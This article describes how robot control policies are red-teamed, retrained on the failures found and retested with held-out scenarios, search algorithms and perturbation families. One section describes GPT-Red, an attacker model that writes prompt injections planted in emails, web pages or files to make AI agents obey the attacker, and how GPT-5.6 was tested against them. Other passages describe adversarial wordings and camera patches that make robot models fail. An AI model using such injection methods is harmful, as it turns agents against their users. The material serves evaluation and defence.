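# Held-out adversarial search for robot policies retrained on found failures

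## How robot policies are searched for failures and retrained on them

Held-out adversarial search tests a robot's control program after engineers have retrained it on its own failures. Adversarial search means deliberately looking for conditions in which the robot fails, such as an awkwardly shaped object, a lamp in a new place or an instruction in unusual words. Engineers often add these conditions to the training data, and the robot usually handles them better afterwards. The original search is then of little use as a test, because it examined the program before retraining and its results were used in that retraining. In a held-out search, the method, scenarios and results had no part in the retraining.

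### Policies, rollouts and scenarios

A policy is the learned program that turns a robot's observations into actions. Some policies do a single job, such as pushing a plug into a socket, and use little more than joint angles and a target position. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a larger policy built on a pretrained vision-language model. It takes camera images and a written instruction, and can attempt many tasks. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, in simulation or on hardware. Testers usually score each rollout as either a success or a failure. Because the same policy may succeed once and then fail in what looks like the same situation, they run several rollouts and record the share that succeed.

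A scenario is one full setting of everything the tester may vary, such as object shape, lighting, start position or wording. A perturbation family is one kind of change to a scenario, such as lighting or object geometry. Even a modest set of families allows far more scenarios than anyone can run. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes each tabletop scene by 25 numbers, which set the positions of the objects, the camera and the lamp, and the colours of the table and its reflections. Trying three values of each number would take more than 800 billion scenarios.

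It is rarely possible to prove mathematically that no failure exists, at least for large neural networks. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the only feasible option for large, complex systems is often to treat them as black boxes, by exposing them to many conditions and watching what they do without reasoning about their internals. They distinguish between finding a failure, finding the most probable failure, and estimating how often failures will happen.

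*VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) picked test scenes far from the training data of three policies, and the policies failed in 1,108 of the 1,200 scenes (92%). Like other failure rates from adversarial searches, this measures how well the selection worked. It doesn't estimate how often the same robots would fail in normal use, where scenes aren't chosen for their difficulty.

### The search loop

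Most adversarial searches repeat the same cycle. An algorithm or a person proposes a batch of scenarios, the tester runs the policy in each one and scores the outcome, and the scores shape the next batch. The cycle stops when it reaches the search budget, which is a limit on the number of rollouts or the computing time. A found failure is a scenario in which the policy failed during the search.

The search depends heavily on how rollouts are scored. If a rollout can only succeed or fail, ten rollouts of a scenario have only eleven possible scores, so many scenarios will tie. Corso and colleagues describe a more informative score, a cost function that falls steadily as the behaviour becomes less safe. For two vehicles, it might be the closest distance between them, so that a near miss scores lower than a comfortable pass and the search moves towards a collision. For a robot that opens drawers,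 the score can be the distance the drawer travelled.

The tester also has to keep the scenarios fair. Otherwise, the search can cause failures by making the task impossible, for example by hiding the bowl the robot must pick up. Zhao and colleagues therefore repair each proposed scene so that it fits the instruction again. If the robot must take the bowl next to the plate, and the search has moved the two far apart, a repair step brings them back together with the smallest possible change. They also give a scene no credit if the policy fails in all of its rollouts, because they want scenes in which it sometimes succeeds and can learn from its own successes. That rule makes sense for collecting training data, but someone who reused the tool as a safety test would need to remove it, or the search would pass over scenes in which the policy always fails.

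### Ways of proposing scenarios

Random sampling draws scenarios from a fixed range without using earlier results. VLATest, the testing tool that supplies Liao and colleagues' candidate scenes, works this way. The method is easy to run and describe, but when failures are rare it may need an impractical number of rollouts to find one.

Evolutionary methods maintain a population of scenarios, keep those in which the policy does worst, and mutate or combine them to make the next batch. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of scenarios from a probability distribution, keeps the most damaging fraction, and refits the distribution to that fraction. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, also maintains a distribution and adapts its width and direction based on the results. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm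 to compute disturbances to the robot's actions that target the original policy, then injects them at random during retraining.

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts the scores of untried scenarios and the uncertainty of each prediction, and the algorithm uses both to choose the next scenario to test. This suits cases where each rollout takes a lot of time or compute. The usual model, a Gaussian process, works poorly with many variables or a very large number of results.

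A reinforcement-learning adversary is a second learned program that earns a reward when the robot fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) uses one to find the most likely path to a failure. In *RoboMD* (2024), Sagar, Duan and colleagues first use labelled successes and failures of a manipulation policy to build a map that places conditions with similar outcomes close together. Their adversary then explores the map, which takes much less work than running the robot at every step.

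Quality-diversity search aims for a collection of different failures. Zhao and colleagues sort scenes into cells according to the VLA's internal activity at the start of a rollout, and score each new scene by how much it adds to its cell. A scene in an empty cell can score well even if the search has already found worse failures in other cells. They also mention a sister method that applies the same principle to the wording of instructions and leaves the scene unchanged.

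Language models can also propose scenarios. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), an adversary reads the policy and the records of its attempts, identifies a weakness, and proposes the scene changes most likely to make the policy fail. Most robot testers can't read the policy directly because it is a neural network, so they must infer its weaknesses from its behaviour.

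People still search for failures by hand, usually by writing a benchmark of scenes they expect to be hard. Liao and colleagues object that such benchmarks take a lot of labour and cover few kinds of change.

### The Geometric Red-Teaming experiment

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually clear example of searching, retraining and retesting. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched for object shapes that make a policy fail. "Red-teaming" is a cybersecurity term for attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does.

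The search starts from a mesh, a three-dimensional computer model of an ordinary object. A person or a vision-language model selects a few "handle" points on its surface that the search can move, while "anchor" points stay fixed. Software then bends the rest of the mesh smoothly to fit. On a USB plug, the anchors kept the connector head close to its original shape, and the algorithm could reshape the rest.

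An evolutionary algorithm chose how far to move the handles. It proposed ten shapes per round, and for the plug-inserting task the simulator ran the policy 128 times on each shape from varied starting positions. The algorithm started the next round from the shapes with the lowest success rates and adjusted a random half of the settings. Ten rounds took about 12,800 rollouts. Goel and colleagues call the resulting damaging shapes CrashShapes.

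The team used two of the CrashShapes, CS-1 and CS-2, to retrain an insertion policy that works from positions rather than camera data. They trained one copy on CS-1 and another on CS-2, each along with the ordinary plug. They trained a different policy, which receives a cloud of surface points from depth cameras, on five CrashShapes at once. They then printed CS-1 and CS-2 in plastic and tested the position-based policies on a physical arm, with 40 trials per shape and no further training.

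| Training shapes (with the ordinary plug) and setting | CrashShape before | CrashShape after | Ordinary plug before | Ordinary plug after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-1, simulation | 25.0% | 87.8% | 96% | 87.5% |
| CS-2, simulation | 45.0% | 93.8% | 96% | 96.0% |
| Five shapes, point-cloud policy, simulation | 31.3% | 81.3% | 86% | 87.3% |
| CS-1, hardware | 22.5% | 90.0% | 90% | 85.0% |
| CS-2, hardware | 55.0% | 82.5% | 90% | 95.0% |

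These are large gains. On the physical arm, success with CS-1 rose from 9 of 40 trials to 36 of 40, well beyond what chance could explain. The result shows that it was always possible to insert the strange plugs, that a policy of this kind can learn to do so with quite simple retraining, and that what it learns in the simulator transfers to a real robot.

The table doesn't show whether the policy became any better at plugs it had not trained on, because the team tested each policy there only on shapes from its own training set, including the ordinary plug. A policy that had merely memorised two plugs would have produced the same figures, so they don't establish Goel and colleagues' conclusion that their method offers a way to improve robustness "without overfitting". The team could have tested the CS-1 policy on CS-2 and the CS-2 policy on CS-1 with plugs they had already printed, but their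 hardware results leave both entries blank. They also don't report a new search against any of the retrained policies.

Sagar and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a policy on the failures RoboMD ranked highest raised its accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%, apparently across 21 variations they had listed beforehand.

After retraining their three policies, Liao and colleagues generated 1,200 new test scenes. The retrained policies failed in 517 of them, or 43%, down from the earlier 92%. Replaying old scenes could not have revealed how often the policies would fail in new ones. The researchers inspected the remaining failures and found recurring faults, such as a jitter in the arm that pushed the object out of place and erratic movements that took it out of the camera's view.

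### Why the first search stops being evidence

After a policy is retrained on the failures found, a high score on them could mean that it has learned something general about the task or only that it has learned those particular cases. The training set can also extend well beyond the failures found. In *RoboCoEvo* (2026), an agent takes an observed failure and shifts the robot and objects in the simulator to produce more training scenes with the same failure mode, meaning the same underlying cause. This is a sensible way to get more out of a few failures, but a tester who later picks a "new" scenario close to an old failure may well be picking one that the policy was trained on.

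Some of the failures found were due to chance. A policy that usually succeeds in a scenario will occasionally fail there, and a search that tries thousands of scenarios and keeps the worst scores will collect some of these chance failures. The policy will succeed in most of these scenarios on the next attempt even without retraining, so part of the improvement in a replay may be due to chance. The problem is smaller when each scenario is run more times. Goel and colleagues ran 128 rollouts per shape, enough that a policy that can handle a shape nine times in ten would not score 25% on it by chance. Zhao and colleagues ran four per scene, so two unlucky rollouts are enough to give a failure rate of 50%. Liao and colleagues repeated every remaining failure five more times because their simulator does not give the same result on every run.

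Even when a search finds a real weakness, retraining may fix it only for similar scenes. Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they ran three kinds of search (random sampling, CMA-ES and their own quality-diversity method) over the same 25 numbers. They retrained a separate copy of each VLA on the scenes each search found, holding out a fifth of every search's scenes for evaluation. After training on scenes from random sampling, one of the VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT, improved from 56% to 82% on unseen scenes from the same sampler, but only from 46% to 53% on scenes from CMA-ES and from 47% to 51% on scenes from the quality-diversity search. Testing with the random sampler alone would have shown the 26-point gain but not how little of it carried over to the other searches' scenes. All the evaluation scenes were new to the policy, so the larger gain on random-sampler scenes came from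 the kind of scene and not from repeating training scenes.

Zhao and colleagues saw something similar on their physical robot. In one task, the policy trained on cases found by CMA-ES often moved its gripper to the same spot at the lower right of the bowl. They take such clusters as a sign that the policies had overfitted to positions in their training data.

Retraining can also create new failures. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the VLA π0-FAST on the scenes from CMA-ES, its success on the quality-diversity scenes dropped from 54.8% to 36.9%. All nine of their retrained policies also got worse at the ordinary, undisturbed tasks, by between 1.4 and 28.2 percentage points, although the retraining included a tenth of the original training data to prevent this. Goel and colleagues describe performance on the ordinary plug as preserved, which is fair for CS-2, but the policy trained on CS-1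 fell from 96% to 87.5% in simulation. Its drop on hardware, from 90% to 85%, is two trials in 40 and could easily be chance. The first search cannot have found these new failures, because it ran before the retraining that caused them.

Running the old search again on the retrained policy is worthwhile, but the search may no longer work well because it relies on differences between scores. If the policy now succeeds almost everywhere the search begins, nearly all proposals receive the same score. Zhao and colleagues had to design around feedback that was "sparse and frequently tied" even with the original policies, and *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) treats rare rewards as a recognised obstacle for reinforcement-learning searches. Reusing an adversary like RoboMD unchanged adds another problem, since its map comes from the original policy's successes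 and failures. If the search finds nothing, it may be because few failures remain or because the search had too little guidance to find them.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has a robot arm that uses a learned policy to insert plugs into sockets. Its engineers can vary the shape of the plug, the position of the socket, the starting position of the arm and the lighting. The figures that follow are invented, and they are round numbers to keep the example simple.

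In the first search, the engineers run ten rollouts of the original policy in each of 2,000 scenarios. They flag the 150 scenarios (7.5%) in which the policy succeeds five times or fewer, and set the rest aside.

The engineers retrain the policy on all 150 flagged scenarios. When they replay those scenarios, the retrained policy succeeds in most of the rollouts. The company wants to deploy the arm, but it held back none of the 150, so it has no found failures that the new policy hasn't already trained on.

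## Deciding what to hold out

The company in the example could have held some of its 150 failures out of retraining and tested the new policy on them. How much it learned would depend on which ones it held out. A plug that a different search found in a different simulator is a much better test than one that differs from a training plug by half a millimetre, which is barely a new case. Testers can also hold out more than scenarios, such as a search algorithm, a perturbation family or a group of people.

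### From new rollouts to new teams

The table lists seven kinds of hold-out, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Hold-out | What the test still shares with the retraining | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| New rollouts of trained scenarios | The scenarios themselves | The policy has learned these cases |
| A new seed of the same search | The algorithm, its score and often the same weak spots | The improvement doesn't depend on one run of the search |
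| Unseen scenarios from the same generator | The limits of what the generator can produce | The policy can handle this generator's kind of scenario |
| Another search algorithm | The variables, their ranges and the simulator | The improvement extends to other failures within the same variables |
| Another perturbation family | The simulator, the tasks and any overlap between families | The policy improved on a kind of change it didn't train on |
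| Another simulator, or hardware | The scenarios, if the tester reuses them | The improvement doesn't depend on the quirks of one simulator |
| Another team | Public tools and common assumptions | People with no part in the first search also struggle to make the policy fail |

New rollouts of a scenario the policy was trained on vary only what the simulator randomises, such as the arm's exact starting position. Goel and colleagues ran this kind of retest on their two printed plugs.

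A seed is the number that fixes an algorithm's random choices. A new seed gives a different run of the same search, but that run may still find similar scenes. Zhao and colleagues found that the scenes from CMA-ES clustered around the few configurations that caused the most failures, and a second run with the same score could easily return near copies of them. Unseen scenarios from the same generator rank higher in the table only if the tester has checked that they differ from the training scenarios.

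Driving researchers often use this third kind. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) fine-tunes a driving policy on one subset of recorded traffic scenes and measures the improvement on a separate subset, once at the original adversarial intensity and once at double that setting. The higher setting makes the test harder, but the same generator still produces the scenarios.

If a test generator is too narrow, policies can adapt to it, and drawing more samples from it won't reveal that. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, audited five popular robot benchmarks. One of them, CALVIN, asks a simulated arm to complete chains of five tasks with coloured blocks and counts the tasks completed. When the team drew new task chains from the official generator, the average count for three policies changed by at most 0.11. But the official test always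 starts the blocks from the same positions, while the training data starts them anywhere within a range. When the team drew starting positions from that range, the average fell by between 0.50 and 1.03 tasks, because the policies had adapted to the narrower test.

A second search algorithm removes some of this dependence, though how much the dependence matters seems to vary. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares driving policies trained against different generators of dangerous traffic. Each policy did better against the generator it had trained on. The policy trained against a generator called CAT collided in 29.8% of CAT's scenarios and 38.9% of those generated by hand-written rules, while the policy trained against the rules collided in 34.8% of CAT's scenarios and 29.3% of the rules'. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization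 for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) uses the same simulator and also includes CAT and a rule-based generator, but its averages over six training algorithms show almost no such advantage. In CAT's scenarios, policies trained on CAT crashed 31.3% of the time and policies trained on the rules 31.1%. A tester can't know in advance which pattern a new policy will follow, so it is safer to assume that the policy will do better against the generator it trained on.

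Two search algorithms may also share most of their limits. Zhao and colleagues' three searches all vary the same 25 numbers and use the same repair step, so none of them could find a failure caused by a slippery bowl. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that a VLA trained to resist one kind of adversarial patch (a printed pattern that misleads the camera) also failed less often against patches from two other methods, by 19.1% and 36.0%. This result is evidence about resistance to other patches, but not about resistance to changes in lighting or object shape.

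Changing the simulator or moving to hardware tests a different kind of dependence. Goel and colleagues moved from simulation to a physical arm but kept the same plugs, so their result supports a claim about transfer to the real world but not to new plug shapes. The driving study with six training algorithms tested policies on near-collisions and other rare events that its team picked from recorded human traffic. Policies trained with the study's own method kept an average minimum time to collision of 0.99 seconds, compared with 0.83 for CAT and 0.59 for policies with no adversarial training. This evidence is useful because nobody designed the events to suit a search algorithm, but the recordings come from the same dataset as the training scenes, and the test runs in the same simulator.

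Testers can also hold out whole tasks, in combination with any row of the table. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a defence against adversarial patches on some manipulation tasks and applied it to policies for other tasks. On a physical arm, average success under printed patches rose from 20.3% to 45.8%. The gain can't come from memorising the test tasks, because the defence was trained without adversarial data from them.

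### Three instruction generators and three policies

*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of a second generator. Its method, Q-DIG, searches for wordings that make a VLA fail. For example, a robot that can "push coke can" may not push anything when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

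The Q-DIG paper compares its method with two other instruction generators. Rephrase asks a language model for variants of the instruction without running the robot. Embodied Red Teaming (ERT) gives a model an image of the scene and some example instructions, tests the new instructions on the policy, and uses the most damaging ones as examples in the next round. Q-DIG also tests its instructions on the policy, but it sorts them into eight styles, such as slang or needless adverbs. In each style, it looks for an instruction on which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

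Each generator supplied ten instructions for each of ten simulated tasks. The team randomly chose eight of each ten for training and held out the other two. They retrained one copy of each VLA per generator, then ran every copy on the held-out instructions from all three generators, with 50 rollouts per instruction. Each figure below is based on 20 instructions and 1,000 rollouts, or on 10 instructions and 500 rollouts for the original wording.

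| VLA | Test instructions | Before retraining | Trained on Rephrase | Trained on ERT | Trained on Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Original wording | 97.4% | 62.2% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Rephrase | 90.3% | 63.4% | 90.8% | 84.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | ERT | 66.2% | 53.3% | 91.1% | 66.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Q-DIG | 63.9% | 47.6% | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| π0.5 | Original wording | 96.8% | 96.8% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
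| π0.5 | Rephrase | 90.7% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 | ERT | 62.3% | 72.7% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| π0.5 | Q-DIG | 67.5% | 71.9% | 74.8% | 73.4% |
| GR00T N1.6 | Original wording | 77.0% | 51.6% | 46.6% | 64.8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | Rephrase | 28.2% | 44.4% | 30.1% | 47.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | ERT | 18.1% | 36.1% | 41.9% | 37.6% |
| GR00T N1.6 | Q-DIG | 33.7% | 42.4% | 33.6% | 55.1% |

Training OpenVLA-OFT on Q-DIG's instructions raised its success on unseen Q-DIG instructions from 63.9% to 88.9%. Success on ERT's instructions rose only from 66.2% to 66.9%, a difference easily explained by chance, and success on Rephrase's fell by almost six points. A team that tested only on unseen Q-DIG instructions might have concluded that the robot could now handle unusual wording.

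Training on ERT transferred better to other instructions. It raised success on Q-DIG's instructions from 63.9% to 76.4%, and on ERT's own by about 25 points. Training on Rephrase made OpenVLA-OFT worse on every set of instructions, including the original wording.

The other two VLAs don't follow this pattern. All three copies of π0.5 improved by similar amounts on every generator's instructions, and none had a clear advantage on instructions from the generator it had trained on. The copy that did best on ERT's instructions had trained on Rephrase, and the copy that did best on Q-DIG's had trained on ERT. With GR00T, gains carried over in the opposite direction from OpenVLA-OFT: training on Q-DIG added 19.5 points on ERT's instructions, while training on ERT added nothing on Q-DIG's. So neither generator is the better hold-out in general. GR00T also lost 12 to 30 points on the original wording,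 which is a serious drawback in normal use.

Srikanth and colleagues also report an average for each copy that weights every instruction equally, so the original wording counts once and each generator twice. For OpenVLA-OFT, the average rises from 76.9% to 87.3% after training on ERT and to 82.1% after training on Q-DIG. Both averages after training include the generator that the copy trained on, so the held-out results are in the cells for the other generators.

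The team checked whether a lucky choice of held-out instructions explained the gain. They divided Q-DIG's ten instructions per task into five pairs and retrained OpenVLA-OFT five times, leaving out a different pair each time. Success on the held-out pair averaged 87.1% and varied little. This rules out a lucky split, but the held-out instructions in all five tests still came from Q-DIG.

The three generators are also not fully independent. GPT-4o wrote the instructions for all three, and five of Q-DIG's eight styles come from the earlier work that introduced ERT. A wording that GPT-4o rarely produces would be missing from every row of the table.

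No generator searched against a retrained policy. ERT and Q-DIG tested their instructions on the original VLAs, and Rephrase didn't test on a policy at all. The held-out instructions are therefore a static test set of failures found against the original policy, kept out of training and replayed on the retrained one. A score of 88.9% shows that most of these old weaknesses are gone, but not what a new search against the retrained policy would find.

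Srikanth and colleagues also tested two tasks on a physical arm and report results for one, pushing a Coke can. After retraining, the robot's successes rose from 0 to 7 out of 10 attempts with one unseen Q-DIG instruction and from 8 to 9 out of 10 with another. The first gain is large enough to be convincing, but it comes from a single instruction. In a separate part of the study, 40 people wrote instructions for five simulated tasks, including some meant to confuse the robot. These would have made a convenient hold-out set written independently of the team and its language model, but the results include no success rates for them.

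### The hold-outs for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used several hold-outs together when it tested the language model GPT-5.6. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker model of that name which writes prompt injections. These are instructions planted in an email, web page or file, so that an AI agent reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user. GPT-5.6 trained on some of GPT-Red's attacks, and the team kept the following for testing:

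- The stronger half of a set of attacks. The team ran each attack several times against a model, ranked the attacks by how often they worked, and trained only on the weaker half.
- One whole dataset from each domain, such as web search or function calling.
- The entire domain of agentic coding, in which the model works on software with access to files and tools.
- A live exercise, in which GPT-Red attacked the finished model and could revise its attacks after seeing the responses.
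- Attacks that people had written for a public competition in 2025.

GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts on the held-out attacks, datasets and domain. In the live exercise, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time, and the corrected grading showed that none of the human attacks had worked.

The design is good because each hold-out rules out a different explanation for a high score. For instance, if GPT-5.6 had done well on the stronger attacks but badly on agentic coding, the team would have known that its robustness depended on the type of work. The spread from about 50% to 89% is also more informative than a single average.

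The main weakness of this evaluation is that GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and much of the test. The held-out datasets and domain changed the setting of the attacks, and the live exercise changed their timing, but the attacker was the same. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had also contributed to the training of every OpenAI production model since GPT-5.2. If GPT-Red never generates some class of attack, GPT-5.6 will not have trained on it and most of these tests will not include it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not generate.

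The human attacks are the exception, and a score of 100% on them is encouraging, but they were probably the easiest of the five. People wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed and so could not adjust them to it, and GPT-Red had found more working attacks than the human competitors in an earlier comparison on the same scenarios. Attacks that people wrote against GPT-5.6 itself would have been a stronger hold-out than any of the five.

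A robot team could copy most of this design by holding out one set of objects from each type of task, and all of one type of task, such as opening drawers. Holding out the hardest failures needs more care. A scenario in which the policy always fails may be impossible, so the tester has to show that a person or another controller can complete it. The tester should also rank the scenarios on one set of rollouts and measure the original policy again on another, because some will have ranked as hardest by chance. Ranking by difficulty also doesn't prevent a held-out scenario from being a slightly altered copy of an easier one in the training half.

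### Choosing a perturbation family to withhold

Holding out a perturbation family, such as lighting, means leaving it out of the retraining and then searching it for failures. But families with different names can have nearly the same effect. Moving the camera to the left and moving the table to the right produce similar images, so a policy that trained on one has partly trained on the other.

Researchers met this problem earlier with image classifiers. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) notes that teams were removing the test's corruptions, such as blur or noise, from their training data by hand. It finds that the error on a corruption depended strongly on how similar the corruption looked to the changes that remained in training, so removing a family by name is not enough to hold it out.

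Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure the overlap between two families. They define robustness to a change as accuracy with the change divided by accuracy without it. They then train three copies of a model: one on the first family, one on the second and one on neither. For each family, they compute the fraction of the robustness gain from training on it that also appears in the copy trained on the other family. The overlap score is the average of these two fractions, or zero if the average is negative. It is 1 for identical families and 0 if training on either one gives no gain on the other.

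Suppose, using invented figures, that a policy's robustness to lighting changes is 0.60. Training on lighting raises it to 0.90, and training on camera shifts raises it to 0.66. The gain from camera training is 20% of the gain from lighting training (0.06 out of 0.30). If the reverse calculation, for robustness to camera shifts, gives 15%, the overlap score is the average of the two, 0.175. With overlap this low, lighting would be a reasonable family to withhold from a policy that trains on camera shifts.

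Laugros and colleagues scored the overlap between fifteen standard image corruptions and found that blurs and noises overlapped heavily. They also found two changes that overlapped with none of the fifteen: a plain border around the image and a plain square over part of it. Of four published models that were more robust to the fifteen, three did worse than an ordinary model on both new changes. This suggests that the overlap score can identify families that existing training has missed.

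The calculation needed thirty trained models and two weeks on one graphics processor. A VLA would take much more computation, but instead of scoring every pair, a tester can compare just the two or three families under consideration with those in the retraining data. A smaller policy may be enough for a first estimate.

Besides having low overlap, the held-out change should be one that the robot is likely to meet in use and that the search can control, and it must leave the tasks possible. For the company with the plugs, socket position would be a poor choice if the retraining data varies the position of the arm, because both alter the distance and angle between arm and socket. Plug shape would be better. Lighting is another candidate if the policy uses cameras and the original training data didn't already randomise it.

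Developers would usually like to train on the family they withhold. They can add it after the test, but that produces another policy, to which the result no longer directly applies. Alternatively, they can train several extra copies, each without one family, test each copy on the family it missed, and then train the policy they intend to deploy on all the families. This measures how well the retraining recipe prepares a policy for unfamiliar changes, not how safe the deployed policy is, and a report should say so.

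### Splitting the failures

Most teams will hold out some of the failures they find, usually a random fifth. This works badly when the failures fall into groups of near copies. If six failures have the same cause and each has a one-in-five chance of being held out, there is about a 74% chance that they will be split between the training and test sets. For ten failures, the chance is 89%. The policy is then trained on some members of most large groups and tested on the others.

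Search algorithms produce groups of related cases by design. Q-DIG makes new instructions by mutating earlier ones, so a random split may hold out an instruction whose parent or child is in the training set. The training scenes that *RoboCoEvo* makes from one observed failure are also closely related. The system keeps the training data from every earlier round, so a test scene that leaks into that data stays there in later rounds.

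The remedy is to group the failures before splitting them and keep each group whole. The engineers first watch the rollouts to sort the failures by cause, then use the search records to trace which scenario each one came from. Failures that share a cause or a recent ancestor belong in the same group. Suppose the plug company does this with its 150 failures and gets 22 groups, the largest with 35 cases where the rim of the plug catches on the socket. It could draw five whole groups at random, containing 31 failures in total, and keep them out of retraining.

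Grouping failures by ancestry can put too many of them in one group. Goel and colleagues' search breeds every later shape from one ordinary plug, so all its failures are related. CMA-ES has no individual parents, but each batch depends on the scores of the previous ones. In these cases it is more practical to run several searches from different starting points and hold out whole runs. Separate runs can still reach the same failure, so the engineers need to compare causes across them. A restart doesn't always count as a separate run. For example, when Zhao and colleagues' quality-diversity search stalls, it restarts from one of the worst scenes it has already found.

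Holding out whole causes of failure makes the test harder, and the test then measures whether retraining helped with problems the policy never trained on. The developers will also want to know whether they fixed the problems the policy did train on, which requires new scenarios with the same causes. It is best to keep the two sets apart and report a score for each.

#### Removing near-duplicates

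Grouping relies on people's judgement and on good records, so it is worth checking separately for near-duplicates. The basic method is to find the closest training scenario to each test scenario. As a simple example, *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, a 2026 study of software agents, used four measures of similarity to compare 110 test questions with 174 training questions and with passages of subtitles from the training videos. No pair reached the study's threshold of 0.8. One measure did show that the questions shared topics, which was unavoidable.

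*FocusMem* (2026), on agents that operate websites and apps, compares test and training tasks at three levels: the task's identifier, the annotated example, and the instruction with its changeable words blanked out. It removes any training item that matches a test item at any level. For a robot, the third level would treat "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the cup on the shelf" as the same template. That may be too strict for a test of new objects, but it is right for a test of new wording. Removing items from the training data leaves the test intact.

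When scenarios are described by numbers, the tester needs to measure how far apart they are. Dividing each variable by its range makes centimetres and degrees comparable. It also helps to compare the first camera images, because different settings can produce the same view. Robotics has no standard threshold for how far apart two scenarios must be to count as different. One way to set a threshold is to change a few known failures by increasing amounts and see how far they have to move before the policy's success rate changes.

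Similarity between training and test cases doesn't by itself prove that a leak has raised the score. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a safety monitor for AI agents, tested for this effect. Its test instructions were mostly unlike the training ones (at least 99.7% had a similarity below 0.90), but the descriptions of the agents' tools overlapped more. The study therefore trained another model without the overlapping material and found no consistent drop in performance. A robot team that can run one more round of retraining could do the same, leaving out the training cases most similar to its test cases.

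#### Fixing the split and keeping a log

The engineers should decide which scenarios to hold out before retraining starts and before any program generates variants of the failures. Otherwise, variants of a held-out scenario can enter the training data under new names. The engineers should save the list of held-out scenarios, along with the rule that produced it, in a dated file that nobody edits.

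They also need a third set for tuning. Retraining usually produces several saved versions of a policy, and if they choose the one with the best held-out score, they have used the test to build the policy. Jiang and colleagues openly do this with a small model of their own, reporting the best of several versions on the benchmark itself. That is fair in a study of how easy it is to score well on a benchmark, but it would spoil a held-out test.

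Developers who know what a test looks like can spoil it without copying any of its scenarios. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark for policies that normally train on recordings of real robots. They recorded 120 scripted demonstrations in the simulator, under conditions close to the test's, and used them to train a very small policy for each task. Together these policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials, compared with 92 for a much larger general-purpose VLA.

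The log should record who has seen the held-out material, when, and in how much detail. A weekly score or a summary such as "it still fails with shiny plugs" is enough to influence what data the developers collect next. The log should also cover software. If a language model proposed the held-out scenarios and can access its notes or conversation history when it helps with retraining, those scenarios are no longer held out. An outside team can later use the log to check which scenarios it can treat as unseen and which remain in reserve for another round.

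Finally, someone should inspect what the policy receives during the test. LIBERO-Plus is a set of 10,030 altered versions of a standard simulated benchmark, sorted by kinds of change such as camera position and lighting. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports that LIBERO-Plus's published test program added the settings of the change to the robot's written instruction in 8,493 of these versions. In one camera test, the instruction to put the soup in the basket ended with "view 0 0 100 2 4 initstate 0". A policy trained on such variants could learn to identify the change from the text. For a policy that wasn't, the camera test also tested how well it handled garbled wording, and one policy, Fast-WAM, gained 19.3 points when the researchers corrected the instructions. Reading a few dozen of the instructions would have revealed the problem.

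## Choosing search algorithms that miss different failures

A second search algorithm is a useful hold-out only if it finds failures the first one misses, so a tester has to check which failures each search misses as well as how many it finds.

### The chance that both searches miss a failure

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the effect of using two methods to look for faults in one program. Their mathematics applies equally well to two searches for failures in one robot policy.

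For each failure, a search has a miss rate: the chance that one run, with its usual budget, doesn't find that failure. Some failures are harder to find than others, so the miss rate varies between them. The chance that searches A and B both miss a randomly chosen failure is:

average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B + covariance of the two miss rates

The covariance is positive if failures that are hard for A to find tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. The formula assumes that, for any given failure, whether one search finds it does not affect whether the other does, which would not hold if B started from A's results.

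Suppose the plug company's policy has two equally common kinds of failure: the rim of the plug catches on the socket, or the robot's estimate of the socket's position is wrong. Search A misses 10% of the rim failures and 90% of the socket failures, which averages 50%. If search B has the same miss rates, together the two searches miss 1% of the rim failures (0.1 × 0.1) and 81% of the socket failures (0.9 × 0.9), or 41% overall. Multiplying the two averages gives 25%, and the covariance between the searches' miss rates adds the other 16 points. If B has the opposite weaknesses, together they miss 9% of each kind. B misses half of all failures in either case, so its average miss rate isn't enough to tell how well it would complement A.

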